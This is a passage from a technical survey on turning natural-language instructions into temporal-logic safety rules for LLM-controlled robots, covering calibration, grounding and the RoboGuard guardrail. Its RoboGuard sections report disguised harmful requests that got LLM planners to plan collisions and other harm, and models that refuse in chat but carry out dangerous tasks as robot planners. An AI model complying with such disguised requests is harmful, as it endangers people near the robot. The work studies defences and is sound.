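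Newer results vary widely. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally, and every model got more than 92% right. For linear temporal logic (LTL), *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a purpose-built translator, and *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar rules and retrieved examples to small open-weight models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and tested it on three levels of difficulty in each logic.

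| Source | Translation | Model | Well-formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Planning problems to PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Balyo and colleagues | Game-testing goals to PDDL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 96% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Text to LTL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Text to LTL | NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Text to LTL | Mistral-7B with LTLGuard | 92.8% | 38.5% |
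| Wang and colleagues | Text to LTL | GPT-5.2 | | 35–50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Text to STL | GPT-5.2 | | 45–58% |

Model age explains only part of this spread, since GPT-5.2 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored far lower. The tasks differ more than the models do. A game tester's goal is one part of a planning problem, and the rest is already in PDDL. Zuo and colleagues' models had to write the whole initial state as well as the goal, sometimes from a summary such as "stacked into 2 towers".

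Some benchmarks also mark reasonable answers as wrong. In Wang and colleagues' data, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get them all right. Ambiguous wording in the benchmark also partly explains GPT-5.2's misplaced interval. The original sentence ends "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units", which many readers would take to mean the start of the run.

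There is therefore no general error rate to look up. Engineers have to measure the rate on instructions like those the machine will receive, with reference formulas written by someone who knows what the instructions mean. A program can then compare each translation with its reference. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), for example, counts a translation as correct if exactly the same runs satisfy both formulas, and uses Spot to test this. Once the machine is in use, new instructions come without references. A calibration method uses the instructions with references to decide how far to trust the LLM on the new ones.

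### Building the formula piece by piece

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator that lets the user choose a success rate, such as 99%. The translator asks for help whenever it can't otherwise meet that rate.

It receives an instruction and a list of the robot's skills, and builds the LTL formula one piece at a time. A piece is an operator, a bracket or a proposition. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the result should be

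eventually (red box picked up ∧ eventually (in storage ∧ object put down))

This takes eleven pieces and an end marker. At each step, GPT-4o receives a prompt with the instruction and the formula so far, and generates the next piece.

The system asks the same question ten times and uses each answer's share as a rough measure of confidence. It first discards answers in the wrong format and merges those that mean nearly the same. In the paper's example with five samples, two answers are "red box", one is "red package", one is "green bottle" and one is malformed. With the malformed answer discarded and "red package" merged into "red box", "red box" has a share of 75% and "green bottle" 25%.

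Choosing the most frequent answer at every step produced the right formula for 87.4% of 182 instructions. To do better, the system needs a rule for deciding when an answer is frequent enough to trust.

### Calibration with nineteen instructions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such shares into a set of answers. The set contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses, even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The method needs a calibration set, in this case instructions with known correct formulas.

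For each calibration instruction, the researchers go through the correct formula and record the share that the correct piece received at every step, both for GPT-4o and for a second model, DeepSeek v3. They keep only the lowest share. They use one number for the whole formula because a single wrong piece can make it wrong, and because the steps depend on each other and can't count as separate examples.

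Suppose there are 19 calibration instructions with these results:

| Lowest share of the correct piece | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instructions | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a target of 1 − α with D calibration instructions, the cutoff is the share in position k, counting from the highest, where

k = ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The eighteenth share is 40%, so from now on the system keeps every answer with a share of at least 40%.

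This works because a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise that chance. If it does fall there, its correct pieces all have shares of at least 40% from both models, and the system discards none of them.

Suppose that, for a new instruction, GPT-4o answers "until" six times and "and" four times. Both answers reach the cutoff, so the system asks DeepSeek the same question. If DeepSeek answers "until" nine times and "and" once, only "until" is in both models' sets, and the system uses it. If DeepSeek's set also contains both answers, the user chooses between them. If the two sets share no answer, or the user sees that the right one is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

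A higher target needs more calibration data. For 95%, k is 19 and the cutoff falls to 10%, so the system keeps any answer that appears at least once in ten valid samples. For 99%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 instructions, and that target needs at least 99. Sundarsingh and colleagues used 200, which makes k 199, so the second-lowest share in the calibration set determines the cutoff.

### Results on delivery tasks

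The researchers wrote 1,000 instructions for a delivery robot that can move, pick things up, put them down and take pictures. Of these, 365 were easy, with at most two propositions, 440 were medium, with three or four, and 195 were hard. In each round, they drew 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing, and checked the resulting formulas by hand. They ran ten rounds for each target, with and without the second model.

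| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Pieces needing the user | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | Yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | Yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | No | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | No | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | No | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

The often-quoted 0.378% is the share of pieces that needed a user's help. It is more useful for a user to know that 4% of formulas needed help at least once, down from 36.5% without the second model. The second model also improves accuracy without a user's help. At the 95% target, nobody had to step in, yet more formulas were correct than when the system took GPT-4o's most frequent answers.

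Ten rounds of 20 give only 200 test formulas per row, so a 99% success rate means about two failures. A sample this small can't distinguish 99% from 98%. The success rates also don't quite fit the described design, because 99.24% of 200 is not a whole number.

Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument from the start of the plan to the end. If the robot starts elsewhere, no plan can satisfy the formula, so a verifier would reject every one. The models also often invented propositions that had a valid format.

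The method calls GPT-4o many times. With ten samples per step, even the short formula for the red box takes 120 calls. Five samples per step would halve that number, but in a test at the 95% target without the second model, the share of formulas that needed the user's help rose from 30% to 58%.

### What the 99% refers to

The 99% guarantee is an average over instructions from the same source as the calibration set, so it does not guarantee a 99% chance of success for any particular instruction. If all the failures fell on the hard instructions, which make up 19.5% of the data, about 5% of them would fail while the overall success rate stayed at 99%. A type of instruction that makes up less than 1% of the data could fail every time without violating the guarantee.

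The average also covers possible calibration sets, and the true success rate varies from set to set. With 200 instructions in each set and a 99% target, up to about 9% of calibration sets would give a true success rate below 98%.

The guarantee no longer applies when the instructions are of a different kind from those used for calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the calibration on delivery tasks and tested the system on communication, conversation with people, and exploration. The success rates for the 95%, 97% and 99% targets fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5%. At the 99% target, the failure rate rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas that needed the user's help rose only from 4% to 6%, so a user would have had little warning. Some of these failures were translations that stopped, which is safe, but the published rates combine them with wrong formulas.

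The proof also assumes that the user always picks the right piece when it is offered. Choosing a piece is a different task from writing a formula, but if users made mistakes as often as the experienced researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study, they would get 28% of the formulas that needed their help wrong. That would make about another 1% of all formulas wrong with the second model and about another 10% without it. Asking fewer questions therefore protects the guarantee as well as saving the user time.

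Finally, a formula counts as correct if it is equivalent to the researchers' reference formula, which can itself be too weak. In the formula for the red box, "object put down" doesn't specify which object, so a robot could satisfy it by picking up the red box, leaving it in the kitchen, and then carrying a blue crate to storage. When an instruction is ambiguous, the reference also encodes only one reading. One instruction from Sundarsingh and colleagues tells the robot to deliver a pass from a house to an office, and to stay out of a certain region until it has reached a certain street. The reference lets the delivery begin before the robot reaches that street. A user who wanted the robot to reach the street first would get a formula that counts as correct but doesn't express what they meant.

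### Ten rules at 99% each

A machine usually has several safety rules, and the verifier's result is reliable only if all the formulas are right. The union bound limits the chance that at least one is wrong to the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one of ten is wrong) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10

If ten rules are translated separately, each with a 99% guarantee, the guarantee that all ten are correct is therefore only 90%. This bound is not especially pessimistic, since independent errors would give 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The probability would be higher than that only if errors tended to occur together.

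To guarantee 99% for all ten rules together, each rule would need 99.9%, which would require at least 999 calibration instructions. Calibrating on complete sets of ten rules, and recording the lowest share across the ten formulas in each set, would give the 99% guarantee directly. However, each calibration example would then need ten reference formulas, and the lower cutoff would lead to more questions.

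### Refusing doubtful formulas

Wang and colleagues leave the translator unchanged and use a method called SCP-NL2TL to decide whether to accept its formula. The method combines two signals. First, an LLM translates the formula back into English without access to the original instruction, and another LLM scores how well this English version agrees with the instruction. Second, the translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and a program measures how many are equivalent. The average of the two signals gives a score for how suspicious the formula is.

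The formula with the misplaced interval shows how the first signal works. Its back-translation began "Between 3 and 12 time units from now", and the judge gave it only 40 out of 100 for time constraints. SCP-NL2TL withheld the formula.

A calibration set determines the highest score that the system accepts. If a threshold would let through E wrong formulas among n calibration examples, it is permissible when

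(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and α = 5%, the system uses the loosest threshold that lets through at most nine wrong formulas.

The guarantee limits the share of all instructions whose formula is both wrong and accepted. The error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. For STL, with this limit (α) set to 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's formulas. If errors reached the limit, 29% of the accepted formulas (10/34.7) would be wrong. That is better than the 48% error rate without selection, but far too high for a safety rule. For LTL, the translator made so many errors that the system refused every formula at α = 10% when calibrated on all difficulty levels together. The method worked much better with a translator trained for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations. That translator was wrong only about 15% of the time, and the system accepted 88.9% of its formulas.

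Agreement between repeated answers was weak evidence of correctness. On STL, even when all five formulas were equivalent, they were wrong 37.5% of the time. ConformalNL2LTL also relies on repeated sampling, and its calibration can account for such errors only if they are as common in the calibration set as in use.

SCP-NL2TL also tries to detect changed conditions, which ConformalNL2LTL does not. Before translation, a filter compares the instruction with earlier ones and rejects it if it looks unusual. When the threshold was calibrated on medium STL instructions and tested on hard ones, the filter reduced the share of accepted wrong formulas from 12.3% to 7.6%. When it was calibrated on hard instructions and tested on medium ones, the filter had no effect, evidently because medium instructions don't look unusual next to hard ones. The share stayed at 15.1%, well above the 10% limit.

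### Matching words to objects

A formula can have the right structure and still refer to the wrong thing. "Find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" becomes "eventually (p₁ ∧ eventually p₂)", but a monitor can't evaluate p₁ or p₂ until someone connects them to the robot's vocabulary, where the bag may be called "backpack" and shipping may be "loading_dock". Researchers call this step grounding.

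*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested Lang2LTL, an older translator, in three simulated domains. All its formulas were correct when they used placeholders such as p₁ for the propositions. When the propositions also had to match the system's vocabulary, accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse, where people refer to the same item in many ways. Benchmarks that score only formulas with placeholders therefore overstate how many formulas a machine could use.

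GinSign replaces free text generation with a choice from a list. A small language model first picks an action or relation from the four to seven that the system supports. It then picks objects from only those of the right type, so it can't put a location where an item belongs. With grounding included, GinSign's formulas were correct in 93.4% to 98.3% of cases.

GinSign chooses objects from a list, so it can't name one that doesn't exist, but it can choose the wrong one. If the rule concerns a crate that is missing from the list, GinSign will still pick something. It also depends on training in the domain. When the researchers left one domain out of the training, GinSign's F1 score for choosing objects in that domain, which combines missed and false matches, fell to between 61% and 73%.

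### Checking against fixed safety rules

If experts have already written the most important safety rules as formulas, a program can check each new formula against them. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) does this with a language inclusion check, which tests whether every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the safety rule. If a run satisfies the formula but breaks the rule, the program returns that run as a counterexample and an LLM revises the formula, up to 25 times.

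The test used GPT-4 and 50 driving instructions. Only one of the first translations complied with the fixed rule. After revision, the system produced a formula for 36 of the 50 instructions, and none of the 36 violated the rule. But only 88% of the formulas still matched the instruction, partly because the revisions had added or reordered steps to satisfy the rule.

The program enforced its rule with 0% violations, but the rule is strange. As printed, with the arrows grouped from the right as usual, it requires the car to be at its destination at every moment, including the start. The only exception is a run in which the car at some moment turns right and drives a 500-metre straight simultaneously, without turning left. Almost every real journey breaks this rule, which may explain why so few first translations complied.

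An inclusion check also fails to catch formulas that no run can satisfy. They pass automatically because no run could break the rule. NeuroNL2LTL therefore tests whether its formulas are satisfiable and not trivially true. These tests are worth running, but they catch few mistakes. Of all NeuroNL2LTL's outputs, 86.2% were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

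### What an expert can add

An expert can consider the purpose of an instruction, which none of these programs can do. In the simulated Safety Chip experiments, the robot broke no rules once an expert had reviewed the formulas. Those rules were short, and the expert could compare each one with an English sentence. The errors recorded in Greenman and colleagues' study suggest that review is less reliable when a formula's meaning depends on a detail such as the difference between "until" and "weak until".

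A mistake in the English description, like the one behind the 2023 "stack" rule, is also easy to miss. Reviewers are more likely to find such errors if they test the formula on a few concrete runs. For the robot arm, a single run in which a person enters after a minute would expose the misplaced interval.

Sending only doubtful formulas to an expert saves effort, but whether it is safe depends on how often the translator is confidently wrong. On Sundarsingh and colleagues' delivery tasks, asking an expert about 4% of the formulas was enough to reach about 99% accuracy. With GPT-5.2 on STL, however, more than a third of the formulas on which all the samples agreed were wrong, and an expert who saw only the disagreements would have missed them. For a small set of permanent safety rules, the effort of reviewing every formula is small compared with the harm that a wrong one could cause. SafePilot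 requires this review for each task, but it is impractical for a system such as RoboGuard, which generates new rules while the robot is operating.

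## RoboGuard: safety rules fitted to the scene by a second model

An automaton can reject a plan that sends a robot into a storeroom only if a formula mentions the storeroom, so it can't check a rule as general as "do not harm people". Whether the robot should stay out depends on who or what is in the storeroom at the time. An expert can write such formulas in advance for a fixed workplace, but a robot that explores an office building keeps finding new rooms, people and obstacles, so the formulas have to change while it works.

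Safety rules also depend on the robot's job. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that a delivery robot should avoid construction sites, while a robot helping disaster victims may have to enter them. Their system, RoboGuard, uses a second LLM to write formulas for the robot's current surroundings. RoboGuard also has to cope with a hostile user, who may want the robot to hurt someone.

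### Refusal is not a safeguard

Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and this mostly works when the requests are openly harmful. In the RoboGuard experiments, the GPT-4o-based planner refused 98.75% of such requests without any outside check. But when the researchers disguised the requests, the planner produced harmful plans in up to 92.3% of runs.

Newer models may comply with dangerous requests even when the requests are not disguised. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a real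 robot. Telling the models what the objects were made no difference. Models went along with the burner task in 174 runs on the real robot and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in those runs, although the same models cited these hazards in text.

With only five tasks, each in one wording, the exact percentages don't mean much. But the large drop shows that a model's refusals in conversation are poor evidence of how it will behave as a planner.

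### Three rules and a map

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a set of rules in English and a list of the robot's commands. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

As the robot works, its perception software maintains a map as a graph. The nodes are regions, which are places the robot can drive to, and objects, which include people. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

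The second LLM, also GPT-4o, receives the rules, the commands and the map. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the scene and writes constraints in LTL, and RoboGuard joins them with "and". The model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a disguised request that misleads the planner can't mislead it in the same way. An attacker who can deceive the robot's sensors could still influence the constraints through the map.

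Each proposition in the formulas combines a command with a place or object on the map. Suppose the map has two regions, a corridor and a storeroom, and the robot's only command is "goto". There are then two propositions:

goto(corridor), goto(storeroom)

If the map also shows a chemical spill in the storeroom, the rule about hazardous areas becomes

always ¬goto(storeroom)

If the robot has an "inspect" command and later finds a person, the proposition inspect(person) becomes available, and the second LLM can use it to express the privacy rule.

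These propositions describe the robot's commands, not its position. Suppose the storeroom lies between the corridor and an office. The plan "goto(office)" satisfies the formula, but if the navigation software chooses the shortest route, the robot drives through the spill. To prevent this, the second LLM would have to forbid the office as well, or the translation of the plan would have to list every region on the route. Safety Chip, by contrast, monitors the places a robot passes through.

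### Checking the plan

RoboGuard's second stage contains no LLM. Ravichandran and colleagues print it as Algorithm 1, which takes the plan and the safety formula as input.

| Lines | What the algorithm does | With the plan goto(corridor), goto(storeroom) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Translates the plan into LTL, and then into a sequence that gives the true propositions at each step | Step 1: goto(corridor). Step 2: goto(storeroom) |
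| 3–6 | Builds an automaton from the safety formula and feeds it the sequence | Step 1 is allowed; step 2 violates the formula |
| 7–10 | Returns the plan if the automaton ends in an accepting state, and otherwise returns the safety formula | Returns "always ¬goto(storeroom)" |

After a rejection, the printed algorithm returns a formula that constrains the robot's behaviour, although the paper describes this stage as producing a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows. The formula doesn't list actions, and a robot can satisfy "always ¬goto(storeroom)" by standing still. For the robot to do anything useful, a planner has to propose a new plan that satisfies the formula.

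The algorithm also accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, so a ten-step plan with one forbidden step is rejected even if the other nine are harmless. RoboGuard has no procedure for undoing steps that the robot has already carried out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes filtering plans beforehand, as RoboGuard does, from governing a run with recovery and rollback.

A smaller problem is that the algorithm uses a Büchi automaton, which is designed for endless runs, but checks only its state after the last action. The March 2025 version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* justifies this by calling the formulas "co-safe", which means that a finite run can be enough to show that they are true. That is wrong for "always ¬goto(storeroom)", because a later command could still violate it. The verdict is still correct for this formula, since the automaton stays in an accepting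 state until the forbidden command appears. For more complicated formulas, engineers would do better to use a translation made for finite plans, such as the one in Spot.

### The theorem and its condition

The main theoretical result is that RoboGuard's output is always safe according to the generated formula, whatever the planner proposed. If π is the proposed plan and φ the safety formula, then

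RoboGuard(π, φ) ⊨ φ for every π

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof has two cases. If RoboGuard returns the plan, the automaton has accepted it. If RoboGuard returns φ, any behaviour that follows φ satisfies it by definition.

The theorem holds for every π, so a plan that violates φ is blocked even if a hostile user controls the planner completely. Engineers therefore don't need to predict how someone might disguise a request, and they can replace the planner without a new proof.

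The condition is that φ matches what the designer would consider safe in this scene. The theorem can't establish this, because it also holds for a formula that allows everything. The formula must also be satisfiable, or RoboGuard would reject every plan.

### A missing person and a misread rule

Errors in the map can make the formula wrong. In one test on a real robot, the planner received a disguised request to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no person at first, so the planner proposed only harmless exploration, which RoboGuard allowed. Once the perception software added a person to the map, the second LLM wrote a constraint against driving towards them, and RoboGuard stopped the attack.

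This worked because the robot detected the person in time. If the software never adds the person to its model of the scene, no formula protects them, even though the theorem still holds. Delay also matters, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel another 4 metres under the old constraint if the new one took four seconds to arrive.

Even with a correct map, the second LLM can misread a rule. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, tested RoboGuard on an instruction that included leaving an oven on with its door open. The second LLM wrote

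always ¬switchoff(oven)

which forbids the robot from turning the oven off. The automaton correctly accepted the dangerous plan. In another case, the formula forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not removing it from its outlet. Every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their tests could be traced to a wrong formula. This is what the theorem predicts, since the automaton only enforces what the second LLM has written.

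### The original experiments

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a dangerous area, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and ran all 70 in three types of simulated environment, based on a laboratory, a floor of an office building and the grounds of an office park. That gave 210 runs for each attack method. The table shows how often the planner's harmful plans went ahead.

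| Harmful requests | No guardrail | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Stronger disguise, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Prepared on the guarded planner | | 2.5% |
| The same, and the attacker sees the map | | 2.9% |
| The same, and the attacker sees the formulas | | 3.8% |
| The same, and the attacker sees both | | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% is far too large to be due to chance. The increase to 5.2% is less certain, because it corresponds to about 11 harmful plans instead of 5. It is plausible, though, because an attacker who can read the formulas can look for a danger they don't cover.

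A rate of 2.3% is a reasonable measure of risk for accidental errors. With a hostile user, the risk depends more on whether the current formula has a gap and whether the user can find it. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed about half the time. But attempts in the same scene are not independent, because the formula doesn't depend on the user's wording. All 30 would fail against a good formula, but if the formula has a gap, an attempt may succeed as soon as the user requests an unsafe action that the formula allows.

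The researchers also installed the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot that built its map from camera and laser data as it drove. All 35 disguised requests produced harmful plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. The researchers attribute the better result than in simulation to their having made some of the simulated scenes harder than the real ones. No failures in 35 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

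RoboGuard did not stop any of the safe tasks, in simulation or on the robot. However, there were only ten, all simple requests such as finding the user a place to sit. A guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe task in four would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

Each check on the office floor took one LLM call and about 4,330 tokens. Preparing an attack on the guarded planner took 15 calls and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens, which Ravichandran and colleagues count as an extra burden for attackers. However, an attacker has to find a working request only once. RoboGuard has to check every plan, so after 13 checks it has used more tokens than any of the attacks took to prepare.

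### Removing the step-by-step reasoning

Another experiment on the office floor shows how much depends on the second LLM. The researchers had it write the formulas without first reasoning about each rule. They also raised its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0 to 0.5.

| Second LLM | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
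| Without it | 12.8% | 25.7% |

The automaton was the same in all four versions, so the additional harmful plans got through because the formulas were worse. With reasoning, the higher temperature did not change the failure rate, which suggests that the reasoning made the formulas more stable. Reasoning increased token use by only about 8%, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Tests by other researchers

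Taheri and colleagues repeated the test with the 70 harmful behaviours and found higher failure rates. Harmful plans passed in 4 of the 70 cases (5.71%) with GPT-4o and in 7 (10%) with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A current frontier model would probably write better formulas than either.

They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless requests with a dangerous one. RoboGuard let a dangerous request through in 9.28% of cases and handled only 16.49% of cases correctly. Handling a mixed instruction correctly meant completing all the harmless parts and none of the dangerous ones, and RoboGuard rarely did this mainly because it accepts or rejects whole plans.

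Their own system, RuleGraph, blocked every dangerous plan and handled 83.51% of these instructions correctly. It splits each instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest, and LLM judges check the result at several stages. This is good evidence that several checks can catch errors that a single one misses. But all of RuleGraph's safety judgements come from LLMs, so it has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem.

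The comparison may also be unfair to RoboGuard. In the carbon monoxide detector case, the second LLM required the robot to put the detector on a closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. A model that had seen only the rules and the map would have had little reason to require this, so the user's request may have reached the second LLM in this version.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for RoboGuard, which accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and only 74.7% of the safe ones. But the paper describes RoboGuard's rules as written in advance, so its tests may not have included the part that adapts the rules to the scene. Many of the commands were also dangerous because information was missing, such as what a bottle contained. The paper's own system can ask the user for this information,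 while RoboGuard can only accept or reject a command.

### Reading the scene from camera images

RoboGuard needs a map with correctly labelled objects. Some of the same researchers removed this requirement in a system called CORE, which they tested on a simulated robot and a real one (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*). In CORE, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, identifies safe and unsafe areas in the camera image, such as "around the wet floor sign" or "between the traffic cones". Other software locates these areas on a grid around the robot.

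CORE then limits the motion itself. In the experiments, the robot could move towards the edge of the safe area at no more than a quarter of its remaining distance per second, which is 0.5 metres per second at 2 metres from the edge and 0.1 metres per second at 40 centimetres. This limit would also protect against the route through the storeroom if CORE had recognised the spill.

The experiments show the benefit of adapting rules to the scene. In 30 simulated runs in which the robot's controller headed for an unsafe area, CORE behaved correctly in 93.3%. A version whose rules an LLM had written beforehand, without seeing the surroundings, behaved correctly in only 16.6%. On a real robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, half of which had safe tasks. Most failures came from locating areas wrongly or missing objects.

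CORE's guarantee also allows for mistakes in perception. Its theorem limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe area to δ, and the researchers calculated a guarantee for δ = 10%. A third of that 10% covers scenes the model can't interpret, and the rest covers dangers it detects too late. The guarantee depends on how often the model recognises unsafe areas, which the researchers estimated from 100 images of their own test environments. The detection rate could be lower in a different kind of building, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

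### Doing without an expert

SafePilot and Safety Chip rely on an expert to approve the formulas. RoboGuard omits this review so that it can respond to a person or a spill that nobody knew about in advance. Its safety therefore depends on formulas that an LLM wrote and nobody checked. This LLM's task is also harder than that of the translators in the previous section, because it has to work out what is dangerous before writing a formula.

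The researchers themselves, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, now call for layers of protection in *Beyond alignment* (2026). Their co-author Hamed Hassani told Penn Engineering that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end" (*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026).

Part of the expert review could be restored without losing the ability to adapt. Some dangers are known in advance, such as a stairwell or a room with high-voltage equipment. An expert can write formulas for these once, and RoboGuard can join them to the generated ones:

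φ = φ_expert ∧ φ_generated

Adding a formula with "and" can only rule out more plans, so no mistake by the second LLM can weaken the expert's part. For known dangers, the theorem would then depend on the expert and the map instead of the LLM. The generated formulas would still provide some protection against new dangers, but engineers would have to estimate how much by testing RoboGuard in scenes where they know what the formulas should forbid.

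## Two trucks and a robot arm: from plan to feasible motion

SafePilot, Safety Chip and RoboGuard check symbolic actions. In their plans, "drive truck 1 to its bay" is a single step, regardless of how long the drive takes or what crosses the route. A plan can therefore satisfy every formula and still require something the machine can't do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, lists the usual reasons: a grasp out of reach, a collision, or a dependency between steps.

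Dependencies between steps are the hardest thing to see in a list of actions. A robot arm can easily put a box at the front of a shelf and then, ten steps later, be unable to reach past it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes 2023 tests of LLM planners that did not look ahead for such geometric conflicts. The planners completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished the whole task at most 20% of the time.

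In October 2026, Dai and colleagues at Nanjing University described a framework for turning a plan into motion. An LLM writes a plan and a set of formulas, and a program compares the two. Another program then searches for a motion that satisfies the formulas, using mathematical models of the machines. Their main example has two trucks and a robot arm.

### A truck as a hybrid automaton

The automata in earlier sections only jump from one state to the next. A truck also moves continuously between jumps, so its model has to describe both. A hybrid automaton does this by giving each discrete mode its own equations of motion. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* illustrates this with a thermostat. The table lists the parts of a hybrid automaton in the notation of Dai and colleagues.

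| Part | Meaning | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| X | Variables that change continuously | The temperature x |
| Q | Modes | Off, On |
| F | Flow: how the variables change in each mode | Off: x′ = −0.1x. On: x′ = 5 − 0.1x |
| Inv | Invariant: what must be true during a mode | Off: x ≥ 18. On: x ≤ 22 |
| E | Transitions between modes | Off to On, On to Off |
| G | Guard: what must be true for a transition | Off to On: x < 19. On to Off: x > 21 |
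| R | Reset: new values set by a transition | None, because the temperature doesn't jump |

A guard permits a transition, while an invariant can force one. If the heater is off and the temperature starts at 20 degrees, the temperature after t units of time is 20e^(−0.1t). It falls below 19 after 0.51 units, and the heater may then switch on. It reaches 18 after 1.05 units, and the heater must then switch on.

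The truck has two modes, idle and moving. A transition called "notify" starts the truck, and its reset stores the coordinates of the target. While the truck is moving, its position p changes towards the target g at 1 metre per second:

p′ = (g − p) / |g − p|

When the truck reaches the target, the guard of a second transition, "arrive", becomes true and the truck returns to idle. "Arrive" happens automatically, but "notify" happens only if the plan activates it. The symbolic step "move truck 1 to (10, 10)" therefore becomes an instruction to activate "notify" in truck 1 with the target (10, 10), with the truck starting and ending in idle.

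### The mission and the first plan

Truck 1 has to drive from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and truck 2 from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with coordinates in metres. They must drive at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart. Once both have arrived, the arm unloads truck 1 and then truck 2.

A plan combines steps with two symbols. In "a ; b", step b follows step a, and in "a ∥ b", the two run in parallel. The LLM's first plan was

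(move₁ ∥ move₂) ∥ (pick₁ ; drop₁ ; pick₂ ; drop₂)

so the arm would start unloading while the trucks were still on the road. The LLM also writes formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), of which these are typical:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unload truck 1 only after its drive | always (begun(pick₁) → finished(move₁)) |
| Finish both drives in time | eventually[0,20] finished(move₁ ∥ move₂) |
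| Keep the trucks apart | always (distance between trucks ≥ 1) |
| Be at both targets in time | eventually[0,20] (each truck is within ε of its target) |

The first two formulas concern the steps of the plan, and the LLM writes them together with the plan. The last two concern positions, with ε as a small tolerance. The LLM writes these only after the plan has passed a check against the first two.

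### True, false or unknown

The comparison needs no simulation, because it uses only the order of events that the plan fixes. In "a ; b", b starts when a finishes. In "a ∥ b", both start together, but either may finish first. The program arranges the starts and finishes in a graph and evaluates each formula at every event and in the intervals between events. A formula can be true, false or unknown. "False and unknown" is false, "true or unknown" is true, and "true and unknown" is unknown.

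In the first plan, everything starts together, so the arm's first pick has begun at the very start. Truck 1 has not finished its drive by then, because every step takes some time. "Begun(pick₁) → finished(move₁)" is therefore false at the start, and the "always" in front of it makes the whole formula false. The LLM received this result and changed the plan to

(move₁ ∥ move₂) ; (pick₁ ; drop₁ ; pick₂ ; drop₂)

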